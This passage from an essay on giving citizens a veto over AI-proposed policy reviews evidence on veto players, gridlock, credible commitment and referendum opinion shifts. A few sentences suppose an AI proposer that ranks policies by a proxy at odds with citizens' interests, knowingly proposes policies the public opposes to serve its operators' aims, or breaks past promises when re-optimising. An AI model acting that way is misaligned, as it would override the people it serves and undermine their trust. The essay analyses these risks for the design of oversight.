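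Much depends on whether the proposer's aims conflict with the citizens' aims, which can happen without any intention to deceive. An AI system might rank policies by a measure that differs somewhat from what citizens care about, such as waiting times instead of health. The more policies it searches, the more likely its top choice is to score well for reasons that don't benefit citizens. Citizens who suspected this would have the same reason to distrust the system as if it were selfish.

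In the main model the two sides also meet only once. An AI proposer would face the same electorate repeatedly and could earn its trust through a good record. But policies that citizens reject out of distrust would add nothing to that record.

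## Gridlock and responsiveness in the record of governments

Formal models show that extra veto players can block good proposals, but not how often they do. Political scientists have studied the frequency by counting the reforms governments passed and comparing laws with opinion polls. Most of this work concerns parties, legislative chambers and presidents rather than voters, and very little of it measures whether the blocked proposals were good.

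### Counting reforms in Western Europe

Tsebelis (1999) ran an early test of his own theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, using laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Only 75 counted as significant. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws and decrees. But when he analysed each type of government separately, the effect was statistically reliable only for minimal winning cabinets, coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left.

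Angelova, Bäck and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017). Their research assistants read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and over 200 by the OECD. They recorded about 5,600 changes to social, labour, tax and economic policy in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, an average of about 18 per country per year. They counted each concrete change separately, so a German bill that both subsidised jobs for older unemployed people and loosened their employment protection counted as two.

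Across all governments, the distance between the parties in office made no difference to the number of reforms. Governments introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. They also introduced more when their position differed from that of the governments before them. The predicted number rises from 18 a year for a government with the same position as its predecessors to 25 for the largest change in the data.

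The theory did better for minimal winning cabinets. As the distance between their outermost parties grew from the smallest to the largest in the data, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14. The distance had no clear effect in minority governments or in coalitions with more parties than they needed for a majority. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the usual count of veto players is inaccurate in those cases. The rest of an oversized coalition can outvote a surplus party, and a minority government needs votes from an opposition party that the count leaves out.

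A citizen veto would be legally binding, so the result for minimal winning cabinets is more relevant. It suggests that a coalition partner who disagrees sharply, and whose consent is necessary, can cut the number of reforms by about a third. But this figure comes from comparing each country with itself over time, so it can't show what happens when a country adds a veto to its constitution. Upper chambers and presidents also resemble an electorate more than a coalition party does, but the main analysis leaves them out because they could use their vetoes only under certain conditions, and it was hard to establish whether those conditions held for each reform.

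The count also gives a small change to benefit rules the same weight as a new pension system. A government whose small winset confines it to small changes might make more of them. The number of reforms could then stay the same while their combined effect shrank.

Angelova and colleagues review earlier studies of laws and reforms, which had mixed results. Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, found that veto players limited ministers' ability to change unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 OECD countries between 1973 and 2000. A study of important bills in Ireland from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect, and a study of whether 17 democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions found none. Budgets fit veto player theory better, since in 19 OECD countries, governments with more distant veto players shifted less money between purposes.

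We should expect some of this disagreement even if Tsebelis is right. In *Veto players in presidential regimes*, Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga (2009) simulated presidents, chambers and parties at different positions on a grid of policies. The power to issue decrees mattered consistently, because it lets a president change policy without anyone's consent. The number of parties had mixed effects, and most other rules helped or hindered change depending on the players' positions. Studies that count veto players without accounting for their positions could therefore reach conflicting results.

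### Unfinished business in Congress

The political scientist David Mayhew counted landmark American laws after 1946 and found that Congress passed about as many when different parties held Congress and the presidency as when one party held both. But a count of laws passed doesn't measure how many were needed. Ten important laws in two years is a good record if the country had twelve pressing problems but a poor one if it had forty.

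Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, measures gridlock as the share of issues still unresolved at the end of a two-year Congress. To identify the issues, she went through the unsigned editorials of the *New York Times* from 1947 to 2012 and listed every issue that the paper wrote about at least four times in a Congress. She then checked whether Congress and the president had acted on each one.

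| Congress | Control | Issues left unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | Divided | Nearly three-quarters |
| 2001–02 | Divided for most of the period | 34% |
| 2003–04 | One party | 60% |
| 2011–12 | Divided | 71% |
| Average under one-party control, 1947–2012 | One party | 40% |

Binder found that deadlock rose when the parties moved apart and when the House and Senate disagreed more. Divided control also seemed to raise it, but that estimate just missed statistical significance at the usual level. The formal vetoes in the American system hardly changed during these years, so the results mostly reflect the distance between the players, which fits the winset theory.

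The score for 2001–02 is low because eight of the 35 issues in that Congress arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress acted on all eight. It deadlocked on just under half of the others. Like the European reforms in recession years, this suggests that veto players give way when doing nothing looks intolerable. Neither result shows that the hurried laws were good.

Binder's scores probably understate the deadlock of 2011–12. She counted the 2012 highway law as a success, although it funded the programme for two years instead of the usual six because Congress could not agree on the fuel tax. On the other hand, her list of problems reflects the judgment of a newspaper's editorial board. Some of the paper's readers would have been glad to see Congress do nothing about gun control, one of the issues left unresolved in 2009–10.

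### When policy departs from majority opinion

Polls also let researchers test whether the law matches what most people want. In a 2012 study of 39 policies, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in each American state and found that state law agreed with the majority only about half the time. Matsusaka (2010) examined ten prominent issues in all 50 states and found a match 59% of the time, nine percentage points better than chance.

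These figures measure congruence. Lax and Phillips found that responsiveness, which is how far policy moves when opinion moves, was high at the same time. Suppose ten states each have 55% support for a law and two of them have passed it, while ten others have 75% support and six have passed it. Policy is responsive, because the law is three times as common where support is stronger. But a majority wants the law in all 20 states, and only eight have it.

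*Democratic deficit on salient issues* found the same mismatch in newer data. On seven health and immigration questions, states were more likely to change a law to match opinion when the majority was large. Gridlock would produce that pattern, because a large majority can overcome obstacles that stop a narrow one.

Gridlock is only one possible cause of a mismatch between policy and majority opinion. It can explain why a change that most people want doesn't happen, since someone with a veto may have blocked it, but not why a government passes a law that most people oppose. A citizen veto would help only with the second problem, by letting citizens block the law.

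Gridlock is common in the United States. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared polls with federal policy on 1,779 questions asked between 1981 and 2002. It reports that when 80% of the public favoured a change, the change happened only about 43% of the time, and attributes this to a strong status quo bias in the political system.

Unequal influence may also help explain why policy departs from majority opinion. Veto points alone should hold back the wishes of rich and middle-income people alike. But Gilens and Page estimated that support among affluent people and business groups made a change more likely, while support among average citizens made almost no difference after controlling for the other groups' preferences. Rich and middle-income Americans usually agree, which makes their separate influence hard to estimate, and Bashir (2015) argues that the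 test tends to understate the influence of people in the middle. If Gilens and Page are right, removing veto points would speed up policy without making it follow majority opinion any more closely.

Some state legislatures also answer to a minority of voters. Seifter (2021), in *Countermajoritarian Legislatures*, reports that the vast majority of states have recently had a legislature controlled by a party that clearly or probably won fewer votes than its rival. Electoral districts produce that result, not vetoes. A statewide citizen veto would be a natural check on such a legislature because it counts every vote equally.

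### Laws that voters have challenged

In 23 American states, opponents of a new law can collect signatures to force a vote on it, and the law falls if a majority votes against it. This is a full citizen veto. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, studied 33 laws that faced such votes in ten states between 2000 and 2022. The laws covered subjects from same-sex marriage and the minimum wage to Alaska's rules on hunting wolves from aircraft. Voters upheld 18 and struck down 15.

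Matsusaka compared how legislators voted on each law with how their own districts voted in the referendum. Of 4,192 legislators' votes, 66% agreed with the district. He expects the rate for ordinary laws to be higher, because opponents probably challenge laws on which legislators went against public opinion.

He then tested several explanations for the disagreements. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's opinion, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in competitive districts agreed with their voters no more often than those in safe ones, and neither the prospect of re-election nor heavy media attention made agreement more likely. Pressure from party leaders may explain some of the remaining disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak.

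Legislators may also misjudge what their constituents want. Matsusaka cites research in which some legislators changed their votes after seeing evidence of local opinion. However, his results suggest that most of the disagreement comes from legislators who follow their own convictions, which better polling would not change. An AI proposer could probably estimate opinion on a draft much better than a state legislator can, and this would remove most of the need for a veto if misjudgement were the main problem. The remaining risk is that the AI would predict public opposition correctly and propose the policy anyway, because of the aims its operators gave it.

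The 15 defeats are less informative about cost because Matsusaka uses the referendum result as his measure of what the public wants. Every veto therefore counts as bringing policy into line with opinion, and the method cannot identify a wrongful rejection.

### Old arrangements and new ones in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty meetings come closer to a pure veto, because a single government can block a measure. Van Elteren and Kleshnina found a gap there between revisions and new arrangements, but it narrowed when they looked more closely. Of 1,595 papers submitted since 1991, they classified 366, of which 276 proposed revising something and 90 proposed creating something new.

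| | Revisions | New arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted at the meeting where first submitted | 80% | 38% |
| Recorded at that meeting as not agreed | 2% | 7% |
| Adopted within two meetings | 97% | 83% |

The last row covers a smaller group of proposals, those that sought a formal measure and had a clear later history. It still suggests that new proposals were mostly delayed rather than defeated. Governments sent 30% of them back for further work and accepted another 24% without adopting a formal measure.

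When van Elteren and Kleshnina adjust for the period, the type of site and the route a proposal took to the agenda, the initial gap of 42 points falls to 28, with a 95% interval from 17 to 41. The gap within two meetings falls to about 10 points. Other ways of coding the papers put it at 8 or 5 points, and with either estimate the true gap could be zero. Part of the remaining gap may have little to do with the veto. The treaty's rules require scheduled reviews of many management plans, so some revisions are routine. Governments can also only revise what they once agreed on, which excludes the most divisive subjects.

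Individual cases show how long a single objection can last. In 2022, every government but one on the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for emperor penguins, and the proposal stalled. China continued to oppose protection for the species but co-sponsored a revised plan in 2025 for one emperor colony at Amanda Bay, and that plan passed. The commission for the Southern Ocean, which also works by consensus, adopted a marine reserve in the Ross Sea in 2016 after four years of revisions. Concessions had reduced another proposed reserve, off East Antarctica, from seven areas to three by 2015, but it was still a draft in 2025, after more than a decade.

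### Health, growth and public goods

If vetoes mainly stop bad policy, countries with more of them should not do worse in the end. Researchers have tried to test this by comparing whole constitutions. John Gerring, Strom Thacker and Carola Moreno, in *Centripetal Democratic Governance* (2005), argue that democracies do best when they include many groups within one central authority. They expect this combination in unitary states with parliamentary government and party-list proportional representation. Countries closer to that model did better on eight indicators of state capacity, economic policy and performance, and human development. In 2009 they compared parliamentary and presidential systems on fourteen indicators and found parliamentary systems ahead mainly on economic and human development.

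Unitary and parliamentary government removes vetoes held by regions and presidents, but proportional representation adds parties to the cabinet, and each of those can be a veto player. The result that Gerring and his colleagues report therefore does not mean that fewer veto players are always better. If they are right, bargaining between partners inside a government does little harm compared with letting a separate body reject its finished proposals, as a citizen veto would.

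The same comparison can be read less favourably to central authority. Angelova and colleagues mention work suggesting that consociational democracies, which share power among a society's main groups, may be better at passing measures against unemployment and inflation, even though more parties must agree.

None of these comparisons firmly separates the effects of a constitution from those of the history that produced it. Presidential systems are common in Latin America, and parliamentary ones in Western Europe and among former British colonies. These groups of countries differ in wealth, inequality and many other things that affect health and schooling, and statistical controls remove only the measured differences. Daron Acemoglu made a similar objection in 2005 to Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini's study of the economic effects of constitutions, even though their methods were more elaborate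 than most.

The political scientist Ellen Immergut (1990) compared health policy in Sweden, France and Switzerland, and the Swiss case comes closer to a citizen veto. Swiss doctors and other opponents of national health insurance could threaten to force a referendum, and Swiss governments scaled back or gave up plans that the Swedish government carried through. Switzerland made basic health insurance compulsory only in 1996, after voters narrowly approved the law. Despite this long delay, Switzerland has one of the highest life expectancies in the world. Its wealth may account for that, but three countries are too few to tell.

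### Why the effect of a veto is hard to isolate

The best test would be for many countries to adopt or drop a veto at random, but governments almost never change such rules. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) note that Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished institutional veto players such as upper houses, while Australia and Germany kept theirs. If countries tend to abolish a veto when it becomes a nuisance, the ones that survive will look less harmful than vetoes in general. A country whose citizens already agree on most things may also be more willing to give them a veto, and its smooth record will make the veto look better than it is. Changes like Oregon's in 1987, which applied to school budgets across the whole state at once, are rare.

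The record also omits the proposals that a government drops in advance, and these can outnumber the defeats. Suppose a government has 20 proposals that it would pass if no one could stop it. Facing a veto, it drops eight that it expects to lose, puts forward the other 12 and loses one. The record of votes shows one defeat and a success rate of 92%, but the veto has stopped nine proposals. A low rate of rejection is therefore poor evidence that a veto has a low outcome cost.

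*Data Base and Sampling* describes a study of labour and welfare legislation in 18 West European countries. To address part of this problem, the study added a random sample of failed bills to its list of successful ones. Researchers using this method could count the one defeat in the example, but not the eight proposals that the government dropped. Binder's list of editorials can include some of those, because a newspaper may demand a law that no politician has drafted, but it will leave out any idea that occurred only to a ministry. If a government made an AI system keep its drafts and record which ones it dropped because it predicted that citizens would refuse them, researchers could fill more of this gap.

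### From parties to voters

Most of the vetoes in these studies belong to people who negotiate for a living. A coalition party that dislikes a pension reform can accept it in exchange for a tax cut or a ministry. The fall from 21 reforms a year to 14 happened despite such deals. Voters can't make them, so the same disagreement might block more reforms when voters hold the veto.

But parties also have reasons to obstruct that voters lack. Binder cites the argument that close competition for control of Congress discourages compromise, because a party that expects to win the next election would rather wait for the whole policy than settle for half. Voters may share their party's hopes, but most don't have careers that depend on the government failing. This kind of deadlock should be milder in a referendum unless the parties turn the vote into a contest between themselves.

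The Antarctic figures transfer even less directly. A government that blocks a measure there does so openly, and needs the same governments' consent for its own proposals the following year. Van Elteren and Kleshnina show in a model that this prospect can lead a government not to block a proposal it opposes. A voter in a secret ballot has no such reason to hold back. But a referendum veto takes a majority of those voting, while in Antarctica one government is enough. A proposal with as much support as the emperor penguin proposal had would easily pass any referendum.

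That leaves Matsusaka's 33 laws as the closest thing to direct evidence, but they had already survived bargaining in a legislature, and somebody had disliked each one enough to organise a petition against it. The 45% rejection rate is therefore no guide to how often citizens would reject proposals if every one went to a vote.

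## The gains from stable policy and credible commitment

A count of blocked reforms leaves out everyone who gains because the rules stay the same. A company deciding whether to build a power station cares about taxes and price controls over the next thirty years, so it may invest more readily in a country where those are hard to change. If enough investment depends on this, veto points could do more good than harm, even though they stop some good reforms.

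### A promise worth breaking

Suppose a government promises to tax a factory's earnings at 20%. The factory would cost £100 million to build and earn £160 million over its lifetime. At the promised rate, the company keeps £128 million, a gain of £28 million. Once the factory is built, though, the company can't move it and will keep running it as long as it brings in anything. The government can then raise the tax to 60% and collect £96 million instead of £32 million. The company keeps £64 million, a loss of £36 million. A company that expects this won't build, and the government will collect nothing from the factory.

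Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when the government has reason to abandon it later even if nothing unexpected happens. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published the standard analysis of the problem in 1977. The government in the example may want the money for hospitals, and it may be right that patients need it more than shareholders do. It would still do better if it couldn't break its promise.

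With these figures, the company gains on average by building if it thinks the chance of the tax rise is below about 44%. A second chamber that could and probably would block the rise might be enough to get the factory built.

### England after 1688

The best-known historical version of this argument is about English kings and their lenders. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) describes how, under the Stuarts, Parliament kept asserting its power over the Crown's money and the Crown kept trying to escape it. People who lent to the king had little protection if he decided not to repay them. The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, who had to govern with Parliament.

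*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that England's new political arrangement after 1688 let the government make credible promises about property. The arrangement added veto players, so more groups could protect themselves against a government that wanted to seize their wealth. According to the essay *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*, North and Weingast used evidence from capital markets to show that government debt rose from £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million ten years later and £78 million by 1750. Lenders normally want a higher return from a borrower who owes more, but the rate on government bonds fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1739.

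*1688 and all that* (Hodgson, 2016) recounts that Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson later argued along similar lines. The economic historian Robert Allen is less convinced. He points out that interest rates did not fall straight after 1688, and the 14% rate five years later supports this. He adds that English property had long been secure, that taxes rose after the Revolution, and that nobody has explained how secure government bonds led to the steam engine. The evidence that the Revolution eventually made lending to the government safer is stronger than the evidence that it caused the Industrial Revolution.

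David Stasavage, a political scientist, raised a further objection in a book on public debt in Britain and France. He argued that Parliament reassured lenders mainly when it was controlled by the Whigs, whose supporters included many of the government's creditors. If so, adding a veto player was not enough, because lenders also needed that player to want them repaid.

### Henisz's index of political constraints

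To test the idea across many countries, *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (Henisz, 2000) builds an index of how hard it is for a government to change policy. The index uses the same geometry as Tsebelis's winset, giving the executive, every other veto player and the status quo each a position on a line from 0 to 1. Since nobody knows these positions for 157 countries, Henisz assumes they are evenly spaced and every order is equally likely.

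With an executive and one legislative chamber, the status quo and the two players' preferred policies lie at ¼, ½ and ¾ on the line, in any of six orders. In two of the six, the status quo is in the middle, so any change makes one player worse off. In the other four, the status quo is at one end, and both players would accept any policy in a range that covers half the line. The average range of possible change is therefore (4 × ½)/6, or one third. Henisz defines the constraint as one minus this average, which gives two thirds.

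The general rule follows from the same steps. With *n* veto points besides the executive, there are *n* + 2 points, spaced 1/(*n* + 3) apart. The status quo lies at one end in 2 cases out of *n* + 2, and the players can then agree on a range of 2/(*n* + 3). The constraint is therefore

1 − 4 / ((*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)).

This reproduces the values in Henisz's paper.

| Independent veto points besides the executive | Constraint | Added by the last one |
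|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

Each veto point adds less constraint than the one before, because the earlier ones have already made most changes impossible. Henisz overstates the first step by setting the constraint for an unchecked executive at zero, on the ground that such a ruler can always have what he wants. The formula would give one third, because even a dictator will keep some of a status quo he likes. With that value, the first veto point adds 0.33 instead of 0.67, which is still far more than the second adds.

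Henisz then adjusts for party control. A chamber run by the executive's own party adds little to the score unless its majority is thin or divided. New Zealand in 1990 had an executive, one chamber and independent courts, and would have scored 0.80 if all three had been independent of one another. Because the Labour Party controlled both the executive and the chamber, it scored 0.73. The United States, with a Republican president and Democratic majorities in both chambers, scored 0.83.

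The index does not count the electorate as a veto point, but its formula can include it. If citizens counted as one more independent veto point, New Zealand's score would have risen from 0.73 to 0.83, and the American score from 0.83 to 0.89. On this measure, a citizen veto adds about twice as much assurance in a country with few checks as in one with many.

### What the index predicts

Henisz compared growth in 82 countries from 1965 to 1990, controlling for initial income, schooling, fertility, trade conditions and several other factors. A country that scored one standard deviation (0.33) higher on his index of political constraints grew 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year faster, depending on the statistical method. These estimates also hold the investment rate constant, so they probably leave out some of the benefit, since constraints are supposed to work by encouraging investment.

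Taken at face value, these results imply that New Zealand's extra 0.10 would have added between 0.15 and 0.28 percentage points to growth each year. After twenty years, incomes would be 3% to 6% higher, enough to offset the losses from many wrongful rejections. But the median country in the data scores zero, so the estimates depend heavily on the difference between governments with no effective check and governments with some. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of adding a fourth or fifth check to a rich democracy.

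Henisz also had no historical record of which courts were independent. He applied a rating of law and order from the late 1980s to earlier years, so a country might have earned a good rating because it had grown. When he used actual judicial appointments instead, in a sample of 44 countries, he found a gain of 0.5 points a year with one method and no reliable effect with another.

He acknowledges that constraints can also stop a government from correcting a mistake or responding to a shock, and cites German labour market reform and Brazilian fiscal reform as cases where checks and balances kept bad policy in place. He tests only whether the gains outweigh these drawbacks on average, and leaves the question of when a status quo is worth protecting for later research.

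Telephone and electricity networks are a sharper test of whether credible commitment encourages investment, because they are expensive, take decades to pay off and can't be moved to another country. *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment* (Henisz, 2002) follows more than 100 countries, some of them from the nineteenth century. Ten years after the first country adopted the telephone, an independent African country with average political constraints on changing policy had a 0.8% chance a year of starting its own network. With constraints one standard deviation above average, the chance was 2.7%. After adoption, the same difference in constraints added 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of telephones per head and 0.4 points to the growth of generating capacity. Over fifty years, that comes to about 10% more telephones per head and 20% more capacity.

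This study compares countries with themselves over time and with each other, which addresses some doubts about the growth results. It has less data on other economic conditions because few countries kept records for that long. Henisz and Zelner (2001), in *The Institutional Environment for Telecommunications Investment*, also found that the index helped explain how quickly 147 countries built telephone networks between 1960 and 1994.

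### Unpredictable policy

Fatás and Mihov (2003), in *The Case for Restricting Fiscal Policy Discretion*, studied 91 countries and found that governments that used fiscal policy aggressively made their economies less stable. Each extra percentage point of volatility this caused lowered growth by more than 0.8 percentage points. Political constraints largely explained which governments were more prudent.

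In a later study of 93 countries, *Policy volatility, institutions, and economic growth*, Fatás and Mihov (2013) estimated how government consumption normally moves with output in each country and treated the unexplained remainder as policy volatility. A one-standard-deviation increase in this volatility reduced long-run growth by about 0.74 percentage points in comparisons that followed countries over time, and by more than one point in a simple comparison across countries. *Policy Volatility and Growth* (2006), which uses data on thousands of firms in some 80 countries, suggests that volatile policy slows growth partly by deterring firms from entering productive industries.

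This evidence doesn't show that a veto would reduce volatility. An earlier version of Fatás and Mihov's *Policy Volatility, Institutions and Economic Growth* discusses work in which Acemoglu and others conclude that bad economic policies are mostly a symptom of weak institutions. If they are right, a country with weak institutions might not gain much from a new rule that slowed its spending decisions.

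*Institutional constraints on the executive, investment, and elections* (Canes-Wrone, Ponce de Leon and Thieme, 2023) uses a better method to isolate the effect. In developing democracies, private investment tends to dip around elections because investors don't know who will win or what the winner will do. Across 57 such countries over four decades, the dip was smaller where the executive faced stronger constraints. The results were stronger in presidential and semi-presidential systems with fixed election dates, where politicians can't choose when to hold the vote.

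*Private investment and political institutions* (Stasavage 2002) finds that checks and balances improve a government's ability to commit on average, but that some governments reassure investors without them. A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades may keep promises so that investors come back. Taiwan scored zero on Henisz's index of political constraints from 1960 to 1974, as did South Korea from 1965 to 1984, and both were among the fastest-growing economies in the world.

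### Too few veto players, and too many

Cox and Mathew McCubbins distinguished two qualities that people want in a government. Decisiveness is the ability to change policy when needed, and resoluteness is the ability to keep to a policy once adopted. Adding veto players with different aims makes a government more resolute but less decisive, so beyond some point the extra resoluteness may not be worth the loss of decisiveness.

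The political scientist Andrew MacIntyre found signs of such a point in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Thailand had a six-party coalition government, and some of the parties protected insolvent finance companies that the government needed to close. Indonesia had one veto player, President Suharto. His government closed sixteen banks to reassure investors, but his son, who had owned one of them, was soon back in business under another bank's name. Investors fled Thailand because its government couldn't act, and Indonesia because they couldn't rely on what its government did. The Philippines, which had an intermediate number of veto players, came through better. MacIntyre compared only four countries, and they also differed in how much they had borrowed abroad before the crisis.

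Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti studied a wider set of recoveries from forced devaluations and concluded that the debate had wrongly concentrated on obstacles to policy change. Those obstacles predicted recovery less robustly than the breadth of the chief executive's accountability, which is roughly how much of the public the leader has to answer to. This finding is more encouraging for a citizen veto than MacIntyre's, because a veto makes the proposer answer to the whole electorate. But citizens who can only refuse proposals can't remove a leader who handles a crisis badly.

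Deadlock may also have some value as a signal. *Benefits of Balance*, a study of twenty Latin American countries from 1996 to 2012, argues that the politics that produce deadlock can also make a government's policies more credible.

### Whether a citizen veto would reassure anyone

In the factory example, a citizen veto helps only if the median citizen would vote against the tax rise, and she may well vote for it. Few voters own shares in the factory, many use hospitals, and by the day of the vote the factory is already there. If she is as tempted as the government to raise the tax, she is absorbed as a veto player, and her veto does not protect the company. Stasavage makes the same point about the Whigs. An upper house of landowners or an independent court might protect investors better than an electorate would, for reasons that have little to do with democracy.

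Citizens may also reject a reform that investors were waiting for. Some Swiss cantons gave special low tax rates to international companies, and under pressure from the European Union the government agreed to end them. Parliament passed a replacement in 2016, but voters rejected it in February 2017 and approved a revised version only in May 2019. For more than two years between the votes, the old rules stayed in force, but companies knew that they would end and did not know what would replace them, so investors had little to rely on.

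Some citizen powers allow voters to repeal existing laws as well as block new ones. In June 2011, Italian voters repealed the rule that let water companies earn a set return on the capital they had invested. Like a tax imposed after a factory is built, this changed the terms after investors had committed their money. A veto that applies only before a law takes effect, as with Switzerland's 100-day window, or for a short period afterwards, carries much less of this risk.

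A citizen veto might not last either. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, observe that voters often remove constraints on the executive. They argue that checks reduce what politicians can gain from office, which makes politicians cheaper for a rich elite to bribe, so where institutions are weak, voters may prefer an unconstrained leader. An elite would find it harder to bribe millions of voters than a few dozen senators, so my guess is that a citizen veto might survive where other checks don't, though the theory is about checks held by politicians.

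An AI proposer would make the time-inconsistency problem worse in one respect. If the system looked for the best available policy afresh each year, it would propose the higher tax soon after the factory opened, unless its designers made it give weight to past promises. A better optimiser would be more likely to do this, because it would find more cases where breaking a promise improves the result by its own measure.

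The AI might also revise its proposals often. If it offers an improved version of the same rule every year and citizens approve 70% of these versions, the chance that the rule stays unchanged for five years is 0.3⁵, about 0.2%. Citizens would have to reject nine improvements out of ten to give investors even a 59% chance of five stable years. A law that allowed revisions only every five years would give investors complete certainty between revisions, but would delay improvements by two and a half years on average. Deliberately temporary laws also set the date of the next decision in advance, but they lapse if nobody renews them.

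*The Path of Reform* comes closest to evidence on frequent revision. Across 89 countries from 2000 to 2015, a one-standard-deviation increase in the volatility of a country's institutions cut growth by about 0.50 points, partly by discouraging private investment. The loss was concentrated in poorer countries with weak institutions while they were liberalising their economies, which suggests that even a series of changes in a direction most economists favour can slow growth while the changes are being made.

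But policy can change often and still be predictable. Fatás and Mihov leave out the part of government spending that moves with output in its usual way, because people can anticipate it. If citizens approved a published formula, such as a carbon price that rises by a stated amount whenever emissions miss a target, an AI system could update the price every month and companies could still plan around it. After that, only changes to the formula would need citizens' consent.

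## Opinion shifts toward "No" in referendum campaigns

A government that needs citizens' consent will usually check the polls before it calls a vote, but support tends to be higher in early polls than on voting day. In October 2013 Irish voters kept their Senate, although polls had for years shown a majority for abolishing it. Many British voters supported changing the electoral system until the 2011 campaign, when two-thirds of those who voted rejected the change. If support regularly drops like this, citizens with a veto will reject some proposals that most of them favoured at first. Whether the drop adds to the veto's cost depends on why people change their minds.

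### How far support falls

LeDuc (2002), in *Opinion change and voting behaviour in referendums*, notes that referendum voters take cues from many sources, only some of which, such as parties and ideology, also matter in elections. Renwick (2014), in *Don't trust your poll lead*, added cases to LeDuc's collection of referendum polls from many countries. For each referendum, Renwick compared the "Yes" share among decided voters in polls up to a month before the vote with the "Yes" share in the result. Of 34 referendums held between 1980 and 2013, "Yes" lost ground in 23 and gained in 11, and the losses added up to thirteen times the gains.

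Renwick gives three reasons for the exceptions. Sometimes voters made up their minds long before the campaign, as most Scots had about devolution in 1997. Sometimes a campaign persuades people that the status quo can't last, and "No" looks like the riskier choice. This happened when Danish and Irish voters voted again on European treaties. And sometimes people vote "Yes" to punish politicians who oppose the change. The largest rise in support for "Yes" came in New Zealand in 1992, when most politicians were against electoral reform and a "Yes" would only lead to another referendum the following year.

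The shift in the last few days of a campaign is small. *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums?* (Fisher and Renwick, 2016) compares final polls with results in 99 national referendums held since 1990 in democracies other than Switzerland. The status quo did better than in the final polls by an average of 3.3 points. Excluding 19 referendums where the polls were wrong by more than ten points, sometimes because few people were paying attention, the average was 1.5 points. A shift of that size decides only very close votes. Change won a majority in 12 of the 15 referendums the paper lists where final polls put support for it between 50% and 60%.

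It is sometimes unclear which option in a referendum is the change. Fisher and Renwick treat accepting the creditors' bailout terms as the change in the Greek referendum of 2015, but many Greeks thought that refusing them could take the country out of the euro. Coding that vote the other way would turn a nine-point shift toward the status quo into a nine-point shift away from it.

### Three rules of thumb in California

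People who work on California's ballot measures have rules of thumb that support always falls, that undecided voters end up voting "No", and that a measure that starts below 50% will lose. In *Who Changes Their Minds?*, a preliminary conference paper, Jarvis (2015) tested these rules on 89 measures from 1998 to 2010. The Field Poll, a long-running California survey, had read voters the official ballot wording of each measure. It took the first poll on a measure about 120 days before the election, on average.

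| Position in the first poll | Measures | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Support above 50% | 46 | 26 (57%) |
| Support below 50% | 43 | 16 (37%) |
| More support than opposition | 70 | 38 (54%) |
| Less support than opposition | 19 | 4 (21%) |

Starting below 50% is therefore a poor predictor of defeat, but starting behind the opposition is a fairly good one. One of the four measures that came from behind, Proposition 21 in 2000, is a doubtful case. The first poll used a short description that only a few small counties ended up printing on their ballots. Support was 30% with that description and 55% with the wording that most voters saw.

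Support usually falls. Among people with an opinion, the "Yes" share dropped by nearly 11 points on average between the first poll and the vote, so a measure would have needed about 61% of decided voters at the start to have an even chance. But 14 measures did better than their first poll and 17 fell by more than 20 points, so a starting lead that was safe for one measure could be too small for another.

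The rule about undecided voters fits the averages best. As a share of everyone polled, support in the first poll differed from the final vote by only 1.4 points on average, while opposition rose by nearly 18 points. The simplest explanation is that almost all the undecided voted "No". But many of them may have skipped the question, or they may have split evenly while some early supporters changed sides. The Field Poll interviewed different people each time, so it can't show which of these happened.

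Jarvis also compared groups of voters, using polls on 179 measures from 1958 to 2007. Support fell by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, and among people with more and less education. Most of the fall came in the last month. Support fell more for measures that the Field Poll asked about three times, which probably had the busiest campaigns.

Some of the drop may result from how sponsors choose measures. They are more likely to pay for a campaign when early polls show high support, and an unusually high poll result is partly luck. The next poll would then tend to show lower support even if no voter had changed their mind.

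Opinion has shifted in both directions in recent referendum campaigns. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments, on the family and on care, with 68% and 74% voting "No", after February polls had put "Yes" well ahead. In September 2025 the Swiss voted on a law creating a state-issued electronic identity, which opponents had challenged by petition. Polls put support near 60%, but the law passed with only 50.4%. Voters had rejected an earlier version, run by private companies, in 2021. Support for California's Proposition 50, which let the state adopt new congressional districts in response to a redrawn map in Texas, rose from 48% in August 2025 to 60% in late October and 64% in the vote. Supporters outspent opponents and argued that keeping the old districts would let Texas tilt the next Congress, which is the kind of argument Renwick describes.

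### Attachment to the existing state

Status quo bias, a preference for the existing state beyond what its merits justify, is the most familiar explanation for these shifts. Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988) by giving people different versions of hypothetical decisions. In one version, people inherited money and chose among several investments. In another, most of the money was already in one of them. People chose an option more often when it was the existing one, and the advantage grew with the number of alternatives. Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the decisions with about 630 Americans online in *Revisiting status quo bias* (2021). They found the bias in three, including the investment choice, but little sign of it in a choice of car colour.

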